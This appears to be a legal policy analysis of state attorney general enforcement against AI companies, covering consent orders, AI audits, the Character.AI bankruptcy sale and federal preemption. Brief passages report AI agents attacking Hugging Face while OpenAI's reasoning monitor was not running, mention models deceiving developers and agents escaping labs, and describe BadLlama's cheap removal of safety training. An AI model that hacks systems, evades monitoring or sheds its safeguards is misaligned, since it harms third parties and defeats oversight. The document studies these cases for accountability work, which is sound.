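If both sides agree to change the terms, the judge will usually approve it. If they don't, the side that wants the change generally has to show that the facts or the law have changed significantly. The Supreme Court set this standard for federal courts in 1992, in a case about a Boston jail. The sheriff had agreed to give each inmate a single cell, then asked to put two inmates in some cells because the number of inmates had grown. The Court also held that a party ordinarily can't justify a change by pointing to events it expected when it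 signed.

Because everyone expects AI models to change, a state may have trouble getting a settlement's test revised later. Suppose a state accepts a test of typed conversations, and two years later most teenagers talk to the chatbot aloud. If the state asks to update the test, the company could argue that the state should have foreseen the change. A safer settlement would schedule a yearly review of the test and have a neutral expert decide when the parties disagree.

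An attorney general who wants to change a consent judgment has to go back to the judge, but the FTC can reopen its own orders after hearing the company's objections. In 2023 the FTC proposed changing its order against Meta to stop the company from profiting from the data of users under 18, and Meta challenged the agency's power to do so in court.

### What Facebook's assessors certified

The FTC's 2012 complaint, printed in *Federal Trade Commission Decisions*, accused Facebook of misleading users about privacy. One charge was that even when users limited a post to their friends, the apps those friends used could collect the information. Facebook paid no fine but agreed not to misrepresent its privacy practices, to run a privacy programme "reasonably designed" to address risks, and to get an outside assessment every two years for 20 years. It hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

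In 2017 PwC certified that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. But Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on as many as 87 million users, mostly through an app their friends had installed. As EPIC points out, it collected the data between 2014 and 2016, within the periods the assessments covered. Facebook had learned of the problem from a newspaper in December 2015.

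The FTC did not charge Facebook with any violations between 2012 and 2018 despite many complaints, according to EPIC's *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order*. The agency confirmed an investigation in March 2018, days after newspapers published a whistleblower's account.

The $5 billion settlement followed in July 2019. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had repeatedly used deceptive settings and had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules. In a later order, the FTC lists three alleged breaches of the 2012 settlement: Facebook misrepresented how much control users had, misrepresented what outsiders could see, and failed to maintain a reasonable privacy programme. PwC had approved the controls in that programme.

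The penalty was a record for a privacy case, but it was only about 9% of Facebook's revenue in 2018, or 3% of its revenue from 2012 to 2018. Two of the five commissioners voted against the deal because they considered it too weak. The 2012 order did not prevent the conduct, but it made the penalty possible, because the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act.

### Why the checks failed

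PwC's assessments of Facebook relied too heavily on the company's own account of itself. *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (Gray, 2018) explains that they were attestations, in which the assessor evaluates assertions by the company's managers. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* distinguishes an audit, which uses criteria fixed in advance, from an assessment against a standard that the company sets itself. PwC could truthfully report that Facebook followed its controls even though those controls let apps take data from people who had never installed the apps.

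Facebook chose and paid the assessor, subject to the FTC's approval, and the public could read only redacted reports. In 2013 the assessor, PwC, found limited evidence that Facebook had checked whether its business partners followed its data rules, but still approved the programme. The public learned of that finding only in 2018, from a US senator. The FTC had about 40 full-time employees working on privacy and data security for the whole country, so it had little capacity to investigate further.

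No assessor could have investigated every app on Facebook, so it would be unfair to blame PwC for missing one dishonest developer. But an assessor could easily have found the underlying flaw by building a test app, installing it on one account and checking whether it received data about that person's friends. Gray recommended something similar, urging the FTC to make assessors trace how data moves through a company and examine violations during the period under review. The 2019 settlement adopted part of this approach by requiring the new assessor to do its own sampling and testing instead of relying mainly on management's word. It also requires Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to personally certify compliance.

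*Hoofnagle on Assessing the FTC's Privacy Assessments* notes that state attorneys general, like the FTC, order privacy assessments, and that many policymakers wrongly think these are as rigorous as a formal audit. State attorneys general could easily make the same mistake.

### What an auditor of an AI developer would need

Farley and Lansang (2025) argue that an AI audit has to examine a system's input data, its structure and content, and how the developer trained and uses it. To check compliance with a settlement, the auditor would also need records that the company can't create later.

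| Settlement term | Weak evidence | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test every version before release | a written testing policy | a dated list of all versions, with each one's test results |
| Monitor agents during hacking tests | a description of the monitoring system | logs of when the system was running |
| Let safety staff stop a release | an organisation chart | internal messages and private interviews with staff |
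| Give the public the model that passed | a signed statement | matching digital fingerprints of the two models |

A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the model changes the code, so the auditor can tell whether the company swapped models after the test.

The July attack on Hugging Face shows why logs matter. OpenAI had a system for monitoring its agents' reasoning, but the system was not running. An assessor with the logs would have seen this, but one who asked only whether the system existed could have given OpenAI a clean report.

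Checking complete records is also better than spot-checking. Suppose a company releases 100 versions of a chatbot in a year and fails to test five of them. An auditor who picks 10 versions at random has a 42% chance of finding at least one of the five, and would have to pick 45 to have a 95% chance. A computer can compare the full release log with the full test log and find all five in seconds. The auditor should spend the time saved on checking that the logs are complete and rerunning some tests.

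The company will reasonably object that this access exposes its trade secrets and its users' conversations. The auditor can limit this exposure by doing most of the work on the company's own computers and taking away only the results.

### Who could do the work

Most attorneys general's offices employ lawyers and investigators, and few could examine a large language model themselves. New York's office is one exception, with a research and analytics department that includes data scientists. California is building technical staff outside its attorney general's office, at the state's privacy agency. The agency has created an audits division, which the National Law Review expects to examine companies' systems as well as their paperwork. Kayo, Chong and Myers, lawyers at Freshfields, advise companies to treat the agency's first sector-wide audit in 2026 as a preview. An agency set up to enforce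 privacy law may not be equipped to judge how a chatbot treats suicidal users, but its auditors could at least check logs and data.

Accounting firms already sell many compliance assessments, but people who can test an advanced AI model are much scarcer, and many of them work for the developers or hope to. Specialist groups such as METR and Apollo Research have tested models before release, but usually the developer invited them and decided what they could see. A settlement can remove this dependence on the developer by giving the auditor a right to access, a fixed term and a budget the company can't cut.

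States could also share a team of experts. Five experts at $300,000 each would cost $1.5 million a year, or about $36,000 for each of 42 offices. The total is roughly an eighth of 1% of what Meta will pay the states in an average year. The team could brief every office on the same audit, which would help small states most.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Audits and penalties depend on the company continuing to exist. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. It asked to sell substantially all its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Disney made the opening bid for some of them.

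Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in the case. Several states had begun investigating the company after Sewell Setzer's mother sued in 2024, and they had found potential consumer protection and privacy violations, according to the Illinois Attorney General. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) reports that the notice described a chatbot that posed as a therapist and promised testers their conversations would stay "just between you and me". The states listed nine conditions for any sale. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's standard sale contract included none of them.

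On 14 November the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the platform, at $10 million in cash plus some liabilities. The company asked the court to let it keep the bidder's financial backer confidential because naming the backer could reveal its investment strategy, according to Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*.

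In late November, 42 attorneys general objected. The sale covered the chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, along with IP addresses and the risk scores that Character.AI had given some users. Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out the states' main arguments:

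- The buyer would not have to follow the existing privacy policy or delete data when users asked.
- It could resell the data without telling users, the states or the court.
- Character.AI had told users that it did not sell personal information for money.
- Federal law forbids companies to share the data of children under 13 without a parent's verified permission.
- Bidders had received information about safety failures that the court had not.

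The states asked the court to reject the terms and to exclude children's chats and other sensitive data from any sale.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. Disney will pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Character.AI said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the buyer would keep the service running and that the transfer would exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. Dent (2026), in *Character.AI reaches a deal to sell what's left of its brand*, still describes the buyer as a mystery company. As of 5 December, the court had not approved the sale but had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. Character.AI hoped to complete the deal around the end of the month.

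Excluding minors' accounts is a large improvement, and the states' objection probably helped bring it about. But about 19 million accounts will still go to the buyer, and until late 2025 the app accepted any birth date a user typed. If 5% of the supposed adults were minors, the buyer would receive about 950,000 children's accounts.

Jones argues that deleting children's chats does not remove what a model learned from them, and that some of the personal information may be recoverable. The FTC has ordered companies to destroy models in similar cases, including one against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data from a children's weight-loss app. Character.AI reportedly has records of where each model's training data came from, so the privacy ombudsman in its bankruptcy could find out which models were trained on the chats. The company's creditors would resist destroying those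 models, because the models are much of what the buyer is paying for. Gotberg (2025) told a Senate committee that users whose privacy a company promised to protect and didn't have the same priority in bankruptcy as lenders it hasn't repaid.

### Duties that bind the buyer

A bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the company. Governments enforcing laws to protect the public are exempt, so Kentucky can usually continue its suit, seek an injunction and ask its court to set a penalty. To collect the penalty, Kentucky has to file a claim in the bankruptcy alongside other creditors rather than seize the company's money. The Kentucky Attorney General also sued the founders, and the company's bankruptcy does not ordinarily protect them.

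A "free and clear" sale normally frees the buyer from claims over what the old company did. In October 2025 a bankruptcy court ordered Texas to remove allegations about the pre-2009 General Motors from a privacy suit against its successor, because Texas was using them to seek higher penalties. The suit over the new company's own conduct continued, according to White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Orders Texas to Strike Allegations In State Data Privacy Suit*.

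| Duty | Does it bind the buyer? |
|---|---|
| Obey state consumer and privacy law after the sale | yes |
| Pay penalties for the old company's conduct | usually no |
| Keep the old company's voluntary limits on minors | only if the contract or sale order requires it |
| Follow conditions in the sale order | yes, and the bankruptcy court can enforce them |
| Follow an earlier settlement with a state | uncertain unless the buyer accepts it or the sale order preserves it |

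According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the draft contract with Smirks and Pangs ended the privacy promises when the sale closed. The states therefore need the judge to write lasting duties into the order.

The sale of 23andMe, a genetic testing company with about 13 million customers, suggests how far a judge might go. In June 2025 the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, in *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, held that bankruptcy law does not generally override state limits on selling personal data. It approved the $305 million sale after finding that it did not break those laws. The buyer, a nonprofit run by the company's co-founder, promised to keep the same staff and privacy policy and to let customers delete their data permanently. Several states had agreed not to oppose the sale in return for such safeguards,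 according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

The judge refused to require each customer's consent, partly because customers would notice little change and the buyer might have abandoned the purchase. He also declined to make the buyer act in customers' best interests, because nobody could have enforced that duty. The ruling does not bind the Delaware court, and its reasoning about consent applies poorly to Character.AI, whose users don't know who is behind Smirks and Pangs, whereas 23andMe's customers knew who was buying their data. The original contract required Smirks and Pangs to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer.

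### Models that anyone can download

A bankruptcy court can decide who gets a company's models, but once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them. An injunction binds the developer, its staff and people who knowingly help it break the order, but not a stranger who downloaded the model a year earlier.

In early 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted the weights online. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating. Later that year Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* that they had removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. A settlement requiring Meta to train its model not to encourage self-harm would have had no effect on their copy.

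When people run the model on their own computers, the developer has no logs from them, so an auditor can't measure how often the model fails in real use. A recall would remove the model only from the developer's own website, and perhaps from large platforms that agreed to cooperate.

A state that wants to control an open-weight model has to act before the developer releases the weights. A settlement could require testers to try to remove the safeguards and then measure what the model will do. It could also require the developer to offer the model through its own servers for six months before the release, when the developer can still correct faults for every user.

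## Whether fifty enforcers produce conflicting standards

Eleven states had sued OpenAI by early December 2026, and each could end up with a different court order. Critics of state enforcement call this fragmentation, or a patchwork. These terms cover four problems, and the rarest is probably orders that directly contradict each other.

### Four kinds of fragmentation

| Problem | Test |
|---|---|
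| Conflicting orders | the company cannot obey every order, even with a separate version for each state |
| Orders that differ in strictness | a product that meets the strictest rule on each point also meets the others |
| Repeated investigation | a second office demands records that another office already has |
| Gaps | no state's law, order or open case covers a serious harm |

Reporting deadlines, for example, differ in strictness. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a serious AI incident, while New York's RAISE Act gives 72 hours, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. A developer that reports every incident to both states within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

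Sometimes no single state is the strictest. Zweifel-Keegan compares the rules that California and Colorado will apply from 1 January 2027 to software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a home. California requires a more detailed notice before the decision, and Colorado requires a detailed explanation after an unfavourable one. Colorado also covers software that only assists a human decision-maker. A company that operates in both states can comply with both sets of rules, but doing so takes more work.

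Several offices investigated the attack on Hugging Face. In addition to the 15-state demand and Alabama's subpoena, California opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The FTC reportedly sent its own demand two weeks later. Some of this duplication is useful, because a company that refuses to answer one office may answer another, but copying the same files for several offices protects nobody. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

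SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the same attack, an omission that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers a mistake, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. New York's law may leave the same gap, because its reporting rule on loss of control also covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury. Both laws have a separate rule for models that deceive their developers, but it applies only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

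### One chatbot under three orders

Suppose three invented states each obtain an order against the same chatbot company.

| Subject | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age | 13 | 18 | 16 |
| First-person language | the chatbot may not call itself "I" with minors | no rule | the company may not train its model to say "I feel" |
| User who describes a suicide plan | alert the emergency contact of any State A resident | show the state's crisis line | tell nobody outside the company without the user's consent |

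The company can estimate which state a user is in from the internet connection or billing address and apply that state's age limit. Some teenagers will disguise their location, so the orders would need error limits like those in the Meta settlement. The company could instead exclude everyone under 18 in all three states, which would satisfy all three orders but shut out teenagers whom States A and C were willing to admit.

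State A's rule on first-person language can also stay local, because the company can add an instruction to the chatbot for minors in that state. But State C's rule governs training, and the company trains one model for the whole country, so a change made for State C would reach everyone. The company could train a second model, but it would have to test and update both. If states disagreed about five such features, with two options for each, the company could need 32 versions of the model. The self-harm test described earlier would then grow from 10,500 conversations to 336,000. The company would almost certainly adopt State C's rule everywhere.

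The crisis rules conflict for some users. State A's order protects its residents wherever they are, while State C's protects anyone inside its borders. If a resident of State A describes a suicide plan while visiting State C, one order requires the company to alert the emergency contact and the other forbids it to tell anyone. Knowing the user's location doesn't resolve the conflict, because both orders apply. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, if 20,000 of State A's users were in State C that week, the conflict could affect about 30 people.

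Drafting each order to cover only people physically inside its own state would remove this conflict, because the company could then follow State A's rule in State A and State C's rule in State C. A settlement could also require the company to report any clash with another state's order immediately, so that the two offices could ask a judge to amend one of the orders before a user is in danger.

The states' demands mostly differ in strictness. Texas and Florida want to keep minors off ChatGPT. Colorado's new law lets minors use chatbots but requires companies to take feasible steps to stop the chatbots from simulating emotional dependence with them, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026). OpenAI could comply in all three states by excluding minors everywhere, or by excluding them in Texas and Florida and changing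 the product in Colorado.

### What pushes states apart

Attorneys general ask for different things because their states' statutes differ. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Montana's privacy law forbids design features that significantly extend a minor's use of an online service without consent. A Montana settlement might therefore focus on consent screens. Arkansas bans collecting children's and teenagers' data for targeted advertising, so an Arkansas settlement might focus on what data OpenAI stores.

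Attorneys general also have their own voters and ambitions. The law firm Troutman (2026) counted 30 states electing attorneys general in 2026. In Texas the seat was open because Ken Paxton was running for the Senate, so his successor will inherit his suit against OpenAI and may want different terms. Republican and Democratic attorneys general agree far more about protecting children than about political speech. More than 40 attorneys general signed each of the 2025 letters about chatbots, but few Democrats would want to join an inquiry like Missouri's into how chatbots rank presidents.

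Local juries add to the variation. If each of the ten courts hearing the states' cases about ChatGPT had an independent 70% chance of finding for the state, the chance that all ten would agree would be only about 3%. The real chance is higher, since the juries will see much of the same evidence. But split verdicts don't create conflicting orders. If OpenAI won in nine states and lost in the tenth, it could comply in all ten by dropping the statement that the tenth jury found deceptive.

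Some states hold out for more, as New Mexico did with Meta. *There's another sheriff in town*, a blog post about early research by the law professor Danielle Citron, reports that some attorneys general have also declined to join FTC cases because they wanted stronger terms than the FTC usually obtains.

### What pulls states together

Citron (2016), in *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General*, concludes that the work of state attorneys general strengthened federal privacy norms and made some areas of policy more uniform. Citron interviewed attorneys general and their staff, who have a reason to describe their work favourably, but the large multistate settlements also support the conclusion, because a small committee negotiates each one for dozens of states.

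The eight states that sued OpenAI in October have no such committee, but they share outside lawyers, who will probably propose similar terms in all eight. Drafting eight different safety tests would be expensive and would give OpenAI eight chances to find a weak one. Advocacy groups also spread common wording through model bills. Bloomberg Government reported in February 2026 that lawmakers in Arizona and Vermont had introduced a chatbot bill based on a model bill.

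Settlements can also include a "most favoured nation" clause, which gives a state any better terms the company later grants another state. In 1998 Minnesota won better terms from the cigarette makers than Mississippi, Florida and Texas had accepted, and such clauses then brought Texas alone about $2.3 billion more.

These clauses make it harder for a state to hold out for better terms, because every concession costs the company more. Suppose 20 states have settled with such a clause, and a holdout demands an extra $5 million. If all 20 could claim the same amount, the concession would cost $105 million, so the company has a strong reason to refuse and go to trial. The clause works better for conduct terms if each state can choose whether to accept an improvement, because a stricter age check in one state might be useless in another that already excludes minors.

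Companies usually want to offer the same product in every state. A single version is cheaper to build and test, and staff are less likely to apply the wrong rule to a user. Companies therefore have a reason to offer every state the same deal, even if they could fight some states separately.

A settlement can set the same terms in every state and still serve some residents badly. *Aggregate Litigation Goes Public* (2012), by the law professor Margaret Lemos, compares attorneys general's suits with private class actions, in which lawyers sometimes serve themselves at their clients' expense. According to a review in Jotwell, she argues that public control does not remove this problem. Members of a class action for money usually receive notice and can opt out, but residents represented by an attorney general generally have no such rights. Residents may also have different interests. The parent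 of a 14-year-old may want ChatGPT to check everyone's identity, while an adult who asks it about an embarrassing illness may not. The attorney general is supposed to weigh these interests, but in a large multistate deal may have done nothing more than sign the agreement.

### State laws written for AI

Legislatures have started to add duties designed for AI, and attorneys general enforce most of them.

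| Law | Status on 5 December 2026 | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | large developers publish a safety framework and follow it; developers report serious incidents |
| Texas, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | in force since January 2026 | nobody may build or deploy AI with the intention of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime |
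| New York, RAISE Act | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | similar to California's, with 72-hour reporting and registration |
| Illinois, frontier AI law | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | similar to California's |
| Colorado, automated decisions law | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | notices, explanations and human review for decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters |
| Colorado, chatbot law | takes effect on 1 January 2027 | age estimates, protections for minors and a suicide protocol |

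The laws in California, New York and Illinois cover "frontier" models, the most powerful ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three laws rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, including when a developer breaks its own safety framework. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation when a developer breaks its framework. A framework therefore binds a developer more firmly than an ordinary promise on its website, because the state doesn't have to show that breaking it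 mattered to customers.

New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a unit on 17 November that will pursue violations of the state's RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A separate office in the state's financial regulator handles registration and incident reports, and it opened registration a week before the announcement.

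The Texas law is much narrower than it sounds because it requires intent. A company whose careless training leads its chatbot to encourage self-harm has probably not broken it. This may be why Texas sued OpenAI under an older consumer law. The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to fix a violation, and can seek up to $200,000 for one that cannot be fixed.

Colorado's rules were still in draft in the autumn. The attorney general must complete the rules on automated decisions before January and has chosen to write rules for chatbots as well, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, complains that the drafts differ needlessly from other state and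 federal rules. The Chamber wants companies to have at least 12 months to comply after the rules are published. Its concern about timing is fair, because companies could receive the final text only days before it takes effect. The attorney general's office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber replies that this statement is not binding.

These laws add to consumer law without replacing it. The RAISE Act expressly leaves other duties in place, so a developer can comply with it and still lose a deception case. The Act excuses a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but many UDAP statutes do not. The same false sentence in a safety framework could therefore be lawful under the RAISE Act and deceptive under Iowa law. The developer could comply with both laws by correcting the sentence.

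### Whether states learn from one another

The best argument for variety is that states can try different rules and copy the ones that work. For example, California's data breach law, which requires companies to tell people about stolen data, took effect in 2003, and by 2018 every state had a similar law. Because states acted in different years, researchers could compare them. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2011) estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by about 6%. A national law that took effect everywhere on the same day would have been much harder to evaluate.

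Researchers could also study TikTok's settlement with Alabama. Its two-hour limit applies only in that state, so they could check whether teenagers' use falls more there than in Mississippi. They would need to count time on other apps too.

Chatbot rules could produce evidence of this kind if states published comparable results. Colorado's law lets the attorney general require companies to report measurements of how well their safeguards work. If another state used the same measurements with a different rule, officials could compare the results.

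States do not always learn from experience, though. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, before the original had taken effect, so legislators were responding to predictions and lobbying rather than to measured results. States also have difficulty learning from a rule if companies apply it everywhere, because no state without the rule is left for comparison.

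### When one state decides for the country

One state's law or attorney general can change a product for users in other states. In 2012, California's attorney general persuaded Apple, Google and four other companies to add a place for privacy policies in their app stores, which served users far beyond California. In 2022, Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software, settled a civil liberties group's suit under an Illinois privacy law by agreeing to stop offering its database of faces to most private businesses nationwide.

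Settlements can set national standards without any new law. *Settling Data Protection Law* (Dishman 2021) describes how FTC settlements become unofficial rules because they shape what companies do nationwide. California's SB 53 may have a similar influence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) argues that how the state implements the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

The democratic objection to multistate settlements is even stronger when one state acts alone. In *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* (2018), Lemos and Ernest Young distinguish disputes in which a state wants to set its own policy from those in which groups of states compete to control national policy. They expect the second kind to make polarisation worse. Nebraska's wish to protect its own children mostly fits the first kind. Florida's request to halt the development of new models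 is much closer to the second, since OpenAI cannot pause a model's development only for Floridians.

But the evidence does not show that the most aggressive state's standard usually prevails. In 2018 Google offered a feature that matched users' selfies with paintings, but not in Illinois or Texas, which had strict laws on facial data. New York even amended its RAISE Act, bringing it much closer to California's milder law. The original act allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation, ten times the present limit. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, explains that the governor negotiated the amendment, which became law in March 2026.

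The Constitution also sets some limits. In 1996 the Supreme Court overturned a $2 million punitive award to an Alabama man whose new BMW had been repainted without his knowledge. It held that Alabama could not punish the company for sales in other states that were lawful there. So a court in Iowa should not fine OpenAI for conversations with users in Oregon. But it can order OpenAI to change ChatGPT in Iowa, and OpenAI may then decide that one version for every state is cheaper.

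A state is therefore most likely to set national policy when it regulates something a company does only once, such as training a model or testing it for hacking skills. A national effect is also easiest to defend in these cases, because an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can attack a hospital in any state. An attorney general who wants a different minimum age or crisis message has much less reason to impose it on the rest of the country, and can avoid doing so by limiting the order to users in the state.

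## How far federal law can displace state enforcement

Even a carefully limited state order fails if federal law displaces the state law behind it. This is called preemption, and it comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law prevail over state law. Congress has not passed a general AI safety law, so AI companies and the White House have looked for other ways to restrain the states. So far, these efforts threaten state laws about AI much more than they threaten ordinary consumer protection suits.

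### Forms of preemption

| Form | When it applies | Hypothetical AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Express | Congress says which state laws it displaces | a ban on state laws about training models |
| Field | Congress regulates a subject so fully that it leaves states no room | a federal licence for every advanced model |
| Conflict: impossibility | nobody can obey both laws | a state requires a statement that federal law forbids |
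| Conflict: obstacle | the state law undermines a federal law's purpose | a state bans a test that a federal statute encourages |

Apart from Section 230, little federal law could conflict with a state chatbot case. The more serious risk is that Congress expressly preempts state enforcement, and the effect on UDAP suits would depend on a few words in the statute.

Cigarette law is a good guide. Congress forbade states to impose requirements "based on smoking and health" on cigarette advertising. In 2001 the Supreme Court held that this displaced Massachusetts's limits on outdoor cigarette advertisements, which the attorney general had issued under the state's general consumer law but aimed at tobacco. But in 2008 the Court let smokers sue under Maine's UDAP statute over "light" cigarettes, because the duty not to deceive applies to every seller. It also rejected the companies' argument that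 the FTC's past decisions about tar and nicotine claims preempted the suit. The 2008 vote was five to four, so the distinction between rules aimed at tobacco and a general duty not to deceive could still be challenged.

A broader ban can also stop states from enforcing general laws. A 1978 statute bars states from enforcing laws "relating to" airline rates, routes or services. In 1992 the Supreme Court held that the statute prevented attorneys general from using their states' consumer laws against misleading fare advertisements. A federal ban on state laws "relating to" AI could therefore weaken the cases against OpenAI far more than a ban on laws that "target" AI.

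### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), on 11 December 2025. In it, he complained of "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" and assigned tasks to several federal agencies.

The Justice Department had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. In August 2026 the department backed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its federal suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images (Raw Story, *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). It filed a statement of interest, which gives the judge the government's view without making it a party. Because Minnesota's ban is a law about AI, the filing poses little threat to a state that sues under a UDAP statute. *Justice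 Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that the department formed a second group in November, but this one coordinates the department's own criminal and civil cases involving AI.

Trump also tried to use federal money to discourage state AI laws. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, and states on the list would lose access to some remaining broadband funds. Other agencies had to consider limiting discretionary grants to states that have no conflicting AI laws or agree not to enforce the ones they have. The broadband penalty cannot apply until Commerce publishes its list, and Congress has to authorise the conditions on the money it grants. A state that agreed not to enforce its AI laws could probably still sue a chatbot company for deception, because the agreement would cover only those laws.

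The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This step also has to wait for the Commerce list. The law firm Robinson+Cole's *State AG’s Oppose FCC’s Efforts to Preempt State Laws Regulating AI* describes a letter in which 23 attorneys general told the commission in December 2025 that it has no such authority.

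The order's exceptions for child safety, data centres and states' own use of AI apply only to the bill that Trump told his advisers to draft for Congress. The task force can still challenge a state child safety law that it considers unlawful.

An executive order cannot override a state law because the Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties, not presidential policy. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice. Agencies can sometimes preempt state law through binding rules, but only within the powers Congress gave them. Trump's task force therefore has to persuade a judge that the state law is invalid on grounds other than the order.

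### The FTC's theory about accuracy

Trump gave the FTC 90 days to explain when its deception law preempts state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The agency published a proposal on 7 July 2026, almost four months late, and had not finalized it by the end of August.

The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that AI companies lead people to expect answers that serve the user's goals as accurately as the technology allows, so a company that secretly trains a model towards an ideological goal would deceive its users. The FTC argues that if a state law required this, federal law would impliedly preempt it to the extent of the conflict. Its main example is Colorado's law on automated decisions, which the agency thinks pushes developers to change outputs to avoid liability for discrimination.

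The weakness in this theory is that a company can avoid deception by telling users what it has done. A developer could follow Colorado's law, say so prominently, and still comply with federal law. In *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), Arnold & Porter expects states to make a similar argument. It also notes the FTC's likely reply that a state law can be an obstacle to federal policy even when a company can obey both.

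The obstacle argument also looks weak, because states have enforced their own deception laws alongside the FTC's for decades and the FTC Act contains no express preemption clause. The think tank TechFreedom (2026) told the agency that state deception laws stand unless they truly cannot coexist with federal law. EFF (2026) argued that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has left alone, and that judging which outputs are accurate enough would violate the First Amendment. Twenty-one attorneys general, led by the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), also sent comments.

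Most of the suits against OpenAI would survive even if a court accepted the whole theory, because the plaintiffs are asking for fewer false statements. An order that reduced sycophancy would probably make answers more accurate. The FTC also says that it may be deceptive to misstate how often a model hallucinates, as Texas accused Pieces Technologies of doing. The theory could matter more for a settlement that requires a chatbot to withhold true information about suicide methods. The company should tell users about that restriction, which would leave the FTC little to call deceptive.

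### What Congress might do

The House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025 in a large budget bill. The ban exempted general laws, but only if they treated AI the same way as other systems with comparable functions. Senators then discussed a shorter ban that explicitly exempted UDAP laws unless they put an undue or disproportionate burden on AI. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, according to Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025).

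Supporters of a ban tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill. NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025) announced a letter urging congressional leaders to reject it, and 40 attorneys general had signed a similar letter in May. According to Kelley Drye's *State AGs Push Back (Again) Against Proposed State Law AI Ban*, the attorneys general argued that a ban would stop them enforcing existing laws and put children especially at risk. The House text partly addressed this concern by exempting general laws. But OpenAI could have argued that the exemption did not apply because no other product is comparable to ChatGPT, or because a state had singled it out, and the dispute could have delayed every case.

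The most developed proposal of 2026 is a draft bill released in June by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI.

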